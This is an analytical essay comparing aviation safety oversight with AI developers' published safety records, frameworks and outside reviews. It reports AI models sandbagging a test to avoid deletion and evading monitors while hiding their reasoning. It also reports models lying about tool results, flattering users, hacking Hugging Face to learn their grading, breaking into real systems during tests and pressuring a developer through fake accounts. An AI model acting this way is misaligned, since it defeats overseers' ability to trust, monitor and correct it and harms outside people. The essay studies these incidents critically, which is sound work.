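Crash investigators are separate from the manufacturer and the regulator that approved the aircraft. Indonesia's accident board led the Lion Air investigation and Ethiopia's led the Ethiopian Airlines investigation, with American help. The Indonesian board recovered the Lion Air flight recorder and shared a preliminary analysis of its data with the FAA six days after the crash, which let the FAA quickly identify the role of MCAS. NASA, by contrast, largely judged its own anomalies until a disaster brought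 in a commission.

Many countries also have the power to ground aircraft. The FAA certified the MAX, but other regulators could keep it out of their airspace without permission from the FAA or Boeing. Once the FAA grounded the fleet too, Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe, and the MAX could not carry passengers in the United States for 20 months. The FAA took back the job of checking that the new MCAS design complied with its rules, and it required changes to every aircraft and new training for pilots. The redesigned system compares two sensors and can activate only once per event. The FAA also required that safe flight after such a failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew reacted, which removed the need to guess how many pilots would react too slowly.

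The FAA acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight and nobody died. It grounded 171 aircraft until operators had inspected them and refused to let Boeing expand MAX production (FAA, 2024). A regulator can treat a near miss as a warning, and this is easier when grounding is an ordinary power that it has used recently.

The method behind the December 2018 analysis has received less scrutiny than the aircraft. A National Academy of Sciences review found that the process lacked public visibility, according to Flying. The analysis became public only at a congressional hearing a year later, after both crashes. CNN (2023) reported that the inspector general found the FAA's decision-making after the second crash "aligned with its typical processes" but that those processes were outdated.

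Independent investigators can recommend changes but can't order them. Two bird strikes in 2023 showed that a protective device in the MAX's engines can fill the cockpit with smoke. The inspector general's audit of April 2026 found that the FAA had largely followed its own policies. But the agency's Corrective Action Review Board, the same kind of panel that had considered the MCAS forecast in 2018, had not fully resolved the investigators' safety concerns, according to Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026). AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* adds that airlines' training simulators did not adequately reproduce the problem. Boeing was still working on a permanent fix while delivering aircraft that would need it.

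## What the published safety record of AI models contains

AI developers publish far more about the risks of their products than Boeing told pilots about MCAS, but they write most of it themselves. In late 2026, the published safety record of a leading model consists of the developer's own documents, reviews by a few outside bodies, and incident reports. Very little of it compares forecasts with outcomes, as railways did to get their base rates.

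### Who writes the record

| Part of the record | Who writes it | What the public does not see |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, at a model's release | Most training details and raw test results |
| Risk report | The developer, every few months | Passages the developer redacts |
| Outside review | Non-profit evaluators and government institutes | Evidence the developer asks them to withhold |
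| Incident report | The developer or the tester involved | Most transcripts, and incidents nobody has found |
| Public incident database | Non-profits and international bodies | Most events that never reached the news |

A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards, and outsiders sometimes contribute to it. The non-profit evaluator METR assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research before Anthropic released the model. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run its own tests. It drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

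In a risk report, a company argues how large the overall risk from its models is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier and so revised upward its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

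Companies can only report the incidents they find. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in three cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. In August, while preparing files for METR, it found a fourth case in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the second search could have missed cases too.

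The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, reported another incident that August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Most incident reports don't give the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate such a rate. This rate applies to one exercise under conditions that ordinary customers never face.

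Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor cover the whole industry, but they rely mostly on news reports and rarely include anything a company has kept private. They count incidents but not how often people used the systems, so nobody can calculate a base rate from them.

### OpenAI's scored forecast

The nearest thing to a scored safety forecast is a study that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often a new model would misbehave, then checked the estimates against real use. Their method has five steps:

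1. Take real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

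The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of model behavior. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate, sexual material and encouraging users to depend emotionally on the model. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. An earlier OpenAI model graded the conversations.

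For three of those releases, the researchers already had the results when they did the analysis. The fourth, GPT-5.4, was a fairer test. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after its release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April.

The table gives some of the results, as rates per 100,000 replies.

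| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Someone who had assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

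Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for the older tests. The comparison covers only harmful content, because the older tests did not measure dishonesty. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which was predicted to fall but rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the tests could not predict a change.

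Four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine come from the retrospective analyses. The simulation got all four GPT-5.4 cases right and the older tests got two. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to prove much.

The simulation did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same. The researchers scored both with a formula that penalises a forecast for making the observed count unlikely. If *p* is the forecast rate and *K* of *N* graded replies misbehave, then

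score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and its average would have been slightly worse even without calculator hacking. Its forecast was nearer the true rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need forecasts when behaviour changes, so the average score understates the method's value.

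The GPT-5.4 forecasts tended to be too optimistic, as forecasts for railways and the Olympics have been. They were too low in 12 categories, too high in 7 and exact in 1, and all five errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates. In the median category, the real rate was about 20% above the forecast, and in 16 of the 20 categories it was no more than 2.24 times the forecast. Under reference class forecasting, OpenAI would therefore raise its next forecasts by about 20% for an even chance of being high enough and by about 125% for an 80% chance. These adjustments are based on only one release, and OpenAI has since fixed a technical mismatch that it suspects caused most of the largest errors. But an ordinary system card would not have given a planner the data to calculate even these rough adjustments.

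The study covered only conversations with ChatGPT's "Thinking" models by users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded OpenAI employees, businesses on the Enterprise plan, software that connects to the models directly, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. So it provides little evidence about agents, which take actions on a user's behalf and can do more damage than a chatbot.

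In a separate experiment, the researchers simulated about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones. This suggests the simulation was realistic, but it does not show whether a forecast for a new agent would come true.

OpenAI also chose the categories, the graders and the sample. Outsiders could repeat part of the work with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are still useful, and outsiders could make them without the developer's private logs.

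### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. It has agreed with the overall conclusion every time but has often criticised the argument for it.

| METR's review | Risk assessed | Anthropic's rating | METR's verdict | Main ground for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Agreed | The models' limited abilities |
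| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed | Partly, weeks of public use without a major incident |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed, but called the evidence inadequate | Later tests, and no reports of such automation |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, models of July 2026 | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | The models' limited abilities |
| November 2026 | Automated research, models of July 2026 | Low | Agreed, but with a warning threshold plausibly crossed | Mostly evidence that Anthropic redacted |

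*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, argued that the company's models were very unlikely to contribute to a later catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Its reasons were that the models were unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

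METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the first reason and "mostly" agreed with the other two. METR thought a model could learn in training to avoid writing down its misaligned reasoning, and might recognise a test without saying so. It considered these doubts acceptable because the models were not very capable.

Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure in training on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised its report. METR also asked to interview staff to check Anthropic's other answers, but had done only one interview by the time it published its review, and it could not publish the answers themselves.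 METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions in advance about how its models would perform.

For its March 2026 review, METR (2026) used the risk report, Anthropic's system card and its own measurements. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It wrote that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's system during a test that January, and nobody found out until August. METR's statement was correct, because the break-in did not happen in public use. Still, part of its confidence came from the absence of known incidents, and Anthropic had not yet discovered this one.

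In May 2026 METR was much more critical of Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of tests it had run since and because nobody had publicly reported that kind of automation, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

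By October 2026 METR was less comfortable about misalignment too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the "low" risk rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

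Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July, but said it was plausible that the models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company had revised since its previous report. METR had seen much more private evidence this time. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and list some of the subjects.

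The reviews made the record more accurate and candid. But METR's main reason for agreeing, that the models are not capable enough to do great harm, will no longer hold as they improve. The other common reason, that nothing terrible has happened yet, resembles NASA's argument from 24 safe shuttle flights. Each of the first three reviews also covered a model the public was already using, so METR was not advising on whether to release it.

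### Four companies at once

In May 2026 METR published a broader study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. These agents may be more capable than the models the companies sell. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored such models.

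METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR (2026) also charts individual incidents by how far an agent knowingly overstepped its instructions and how deceptive it was. The chart helps readers judge the severity of known incidents, but not how common such incidents are overall.

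The companies could not veto this report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the project without the public finding out before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published findings will be too favourable even if every sentence is true. Surgeons' death rates in New York similarly improved when surgeons turned away the sickest patients. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend or marginal to its assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

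### From one model to the next

The record mostly describes existing models, while release decisions concern new ones. Small version changes can matter a lot. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released about three months apart, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of OpenAI's 20 categories.

Larger changes in capability can bring larger shifts in behaviour. In one set of tests, UK AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage a task. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. The rate was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A forecast that used those two models as the reference class for Mythos Preview would have been too low by a factor of at least eight. Anthropic's August report counts experience with its earlier models as evidence for the safety of new ones,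 but lists sudden change with scale among its limitations.

Models can also recognise tests and may behave differently during them. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated ones. This is a strong argument for simulating deployment, at least for chatbots.

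The problem is getting worse in alignment tests. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. The institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to, so a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss more. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

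A model that thinks it is being tested may still behave as it would in real use, so a good result has some value. But any difference in behavior is hard to measure. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If test awareness explains it, the improvement may disappear in real use.

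METR relied heavily on estimates of what a model is able to do, and test recognition can distort those too. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that outsiders need to examine the inside of a model because tests of its answers alone are becoming less reliable.

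Severe harms are even harder to forecast because they are rare. Williams and colleagues note that if a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. For GPT-5.4, they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies, and only if their search caught every kind that appeared at least ten times. They suggest deliberately sampling more dangerous conversations and correcting for the bias, but this works only if somebody knows which conversations are dangerous. A new ability may create dangers that no earlier conversation would reveal.

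### The dispute over probabilities

There is no base rate for an AI catastrophe, so people give their own estimates. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A year earlier, Hubinger had co-written the internal review of Anthropic's pilot report, which rated the risk from its models at that time as very low. The two estimates are compatible because the earlier one covers existing models and the later one covers ten years of future models. But no published record lets anyone calculate the ten-year risk from the risk of existing models.

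The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, but there are no similar events in this case. They can also derive one from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which can be good but can be verified only by checking many forecasts against outcomes. That is impossible for an event that happens at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

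*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as saying that if he were advising governments he would call a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable number, but that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. Bensinger and colleagues themselves expect extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with today's methods. A government that based its rules on these estimates would have to pick one without a good reason for its choice.

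The other side replies that a lack of data is no reason for confidence, because it prevents anyone from showing that the risk is one in a million just as it prevents anyone from showing that it is 10%. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, makes a version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught a model to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

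Both sides are right about the numbers. Hubinger's 10% and a company's "very low" are both judgements about an event with no reference class, so the objection to one applies equally to the other. It applies less to forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour, which OpenAI checked within weeks. The two sides disagree about what to do when the risk is unknown, particularly whether developers should have to show that a model is safe or critics should have to show that it is dangerous. Before Challenger's launch, NASA made the engineers who wanted a delay show that launching was dangerous.

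Researchers still disagree about what the incidents of summer 2026 show. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how an evaluation was grading them. Many safety researchers saw this as proof that alignment is failing and will get harder. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists. Cotra's proposal does not depend on who is right. She wants companies to publish the evidence behind their risk judgements so that outsiders can develop standards for assessing it.

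## What AI companies do when their own evidence points to caution

Evidence of risk restrains a company only if somebody has to act on it. AI developers have written frontier safety frameworks, which list the safeguards a company must have before it trains or releases a model with particular abilities. Taken literally, these frameworks require a company to stop if it lacks those safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have followed. But the company that writes a framework also decides whether a model has triggered it, and can rewrite it at any time.

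### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels. If tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company had to meet the next level's security and misuse standards or pause training and release. Anthropic wrote levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more.

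From the start, a footnote to the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 the second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate in such a case.

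Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, so they could have understated its abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models less safe, which is surely true of the three-day delay. It then extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse.

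The policy's clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a convincing case that its newest model was below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It applied the level 3 safeguards without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. These include classifiers, which are separate models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, thinks Anthropic would not have made Claude so hard to trick without the rule, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. His view is credible because he criticizes the old policy in other respects, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

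Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard that month. The standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and from 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such people, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but the company met the standard partly by reducing what it required.

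Something similar happened with research automation. Anthropic's old policy required the company to explain how it had dealt with misalignment risk if a model could fully replace one of its entry-level remote researchers. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. The one that remains is much higher and applies to a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

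### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

That change was part of version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains the promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, chiefly keeping the level 3 safeguards, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting models from theft by foreign governments is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades itself.

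Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, it thought the higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic also argued in the policy that if it slowed down and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead.

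Karnofsky's main defence is about honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years, and he felt great pressure inside the company to conclude that models hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also believes that no leading company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, and that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe its commitments were more binding than they were.

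Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, worry most about the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause. A company bound by such a promise must either pause, which sends a warning that governments might act on, or break its promise and face scrutiny. A company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies release would cause much less alarm. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own safety frameworks without publishing more in exchange. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before releasing very capable models.

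They still came to a fairly favourable view, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had instead left the promise in place and invoked the exception when necessary, it would have had a reason to argue that each model added little to the risk its rivals had already created.

Karnofsky is right that a threshold distorts the measurement when crossing it has serious consequences, as happened with Edinburgh's risk allowance. Removing the consequences is one remedy, but Norway kept them and gave the measurement to outside reviewers. Anthropic has moved a little toward outside review. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. METR's reviews of those reports are the best-developed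 example, though they come after release.

Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept its promise, because it never had to. It removed the promise when its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, before keeping the promise could become expensive. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is.

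The new goals Anthropic has met so far have also been easy. By April 2026 it had met two, by launching ambitious security research projects and by writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Starting projects is much easier than getting results from them, and Anthropic has replaced the research goal with more detailed ones.

### OpenAI's framework and its rival clause

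Under OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was "high" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

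At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by studying what the framework's wording permits.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

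These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old exception, but they still allow small risks from several companies to add up. Suppose six companies sell similar models, and each company's weaker safeguards would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a severe attack. Each could say in good faith that its own contribution is small, but together they would add about six points. The condition that a company stay more careful than its rival doesn't help much, because the others only have to beat the least careful company. OpenAI did not rely on the clause when it released its first Critical model.

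### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set out no safeguards for a Critical model, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still working on the update when Astra approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

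| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
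| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI acted before it was sure that the critical cyber rating applied, publishing *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after its staff concluded that they could not rule it out. Unlike NASA before Challenger's launch, OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. The stricter controls were a significant burden. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and a significant number of research jobs were still on hold in mid-August.

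Even under the framework, OpenAI continued any work on Astra that met the new controls. The framework arguably allows this, since it requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate standards. But OpenAI wrote the standards, judged that it had met them and released the model, all within 27 days. The two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, so the framework alone might have slowed the company less.

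The case for releasing Astra relied on comparisons with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Researchers also gave both models very hard hacking exercises that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

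Other evidence pointed towards caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Those monitors are OpenAI's second layer of defence if the model misbehaves without being told to. OpenAI answered that these results came mostly from tests in which researchers had asked the model to evade monitoring. That distinction is fair, but it makes the case for release depend more on Astra's good behaviour in tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

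The outside evidence on capability was more reassuring. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts still rated the model Critical because they had watched it break into a widely used browser. This is some evidence that a company will give its own model a high rating even when that brings delay and cost.

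The delay was short. OpenAI says it began training another model on 28 August. Within days it had thousands of agents using that model to work on a famous mathematics problem.

### Models held back, and one withdrawn

Anthropic made the most restrictive release decision of 2026 outside any framework. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a consortium that includes Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and repair weaknesses first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a system card without making the model commercially available.

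In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the argument that the software industry needed time to prepare because other models would soon have similar abilities. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, but announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is.

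Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had never treated them as a formal category. So the company restricted the model even though no threshold required it to. Karnofsky could cite this as proof that a company can be careful without a binding rule. A critic could reply that the decision depended on who was in charge at the time, and that nothing obliges Anthropic to repeat it.

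Limited access has since become routine. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and reserved Mythos 5.1 for chosen organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI restricts Astra similarly. In tests that required a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks, and the version for approved defenders completed 92%.

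This gives developers an option between release and cancellation. It protects well against outsiders who want to misuse a model, but much less against a model that misbehaves inside the company. The model that hacked Hugging Face, for example, had not been released to anyone.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The update flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on good results from automated tests and a trial in which users preferred the new version. It began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted that releasing it had been the wrong call. It also promised to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release, even when the measured results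 were good.

The GPT-4o update involved no dangerous capability, so OpenAI's framework did not apply to it. The company had a warning but no rule requiring it to weigh that warning against the trial results. The users who preferred the flattering version were poor judges of whether it was good for them, so the trial results, which were the main evidence for release, partly measured how much users liked being flattered.

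### Grading the companies

Several groups have scored AI companies on how well they keep their promises. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and two colleagues checked 16 companies against the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting the files that contain a trained model, where 11 of them scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security that it kept secret would also have scored zero.

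For the Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades each company on areas such as risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very advanced systems. In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C, and Meta got an F. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. In the July 2025 edition, no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute wants much stricter rules for the industry, but its panel's low grades are broadly consistent with what the companies have published about themselves.

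OpenAI's grade rose from D+ to C+ in a year. The index may have contributed to this, but the institute also changed its indicators between editions, and companies can raise a grade by publishing a document. In July 2025 the index listed OpenAI as the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. By March 2026 Anthropic had also published its policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. The index may have encouraged this, but new laws and staff pressure are equally plausible causes.

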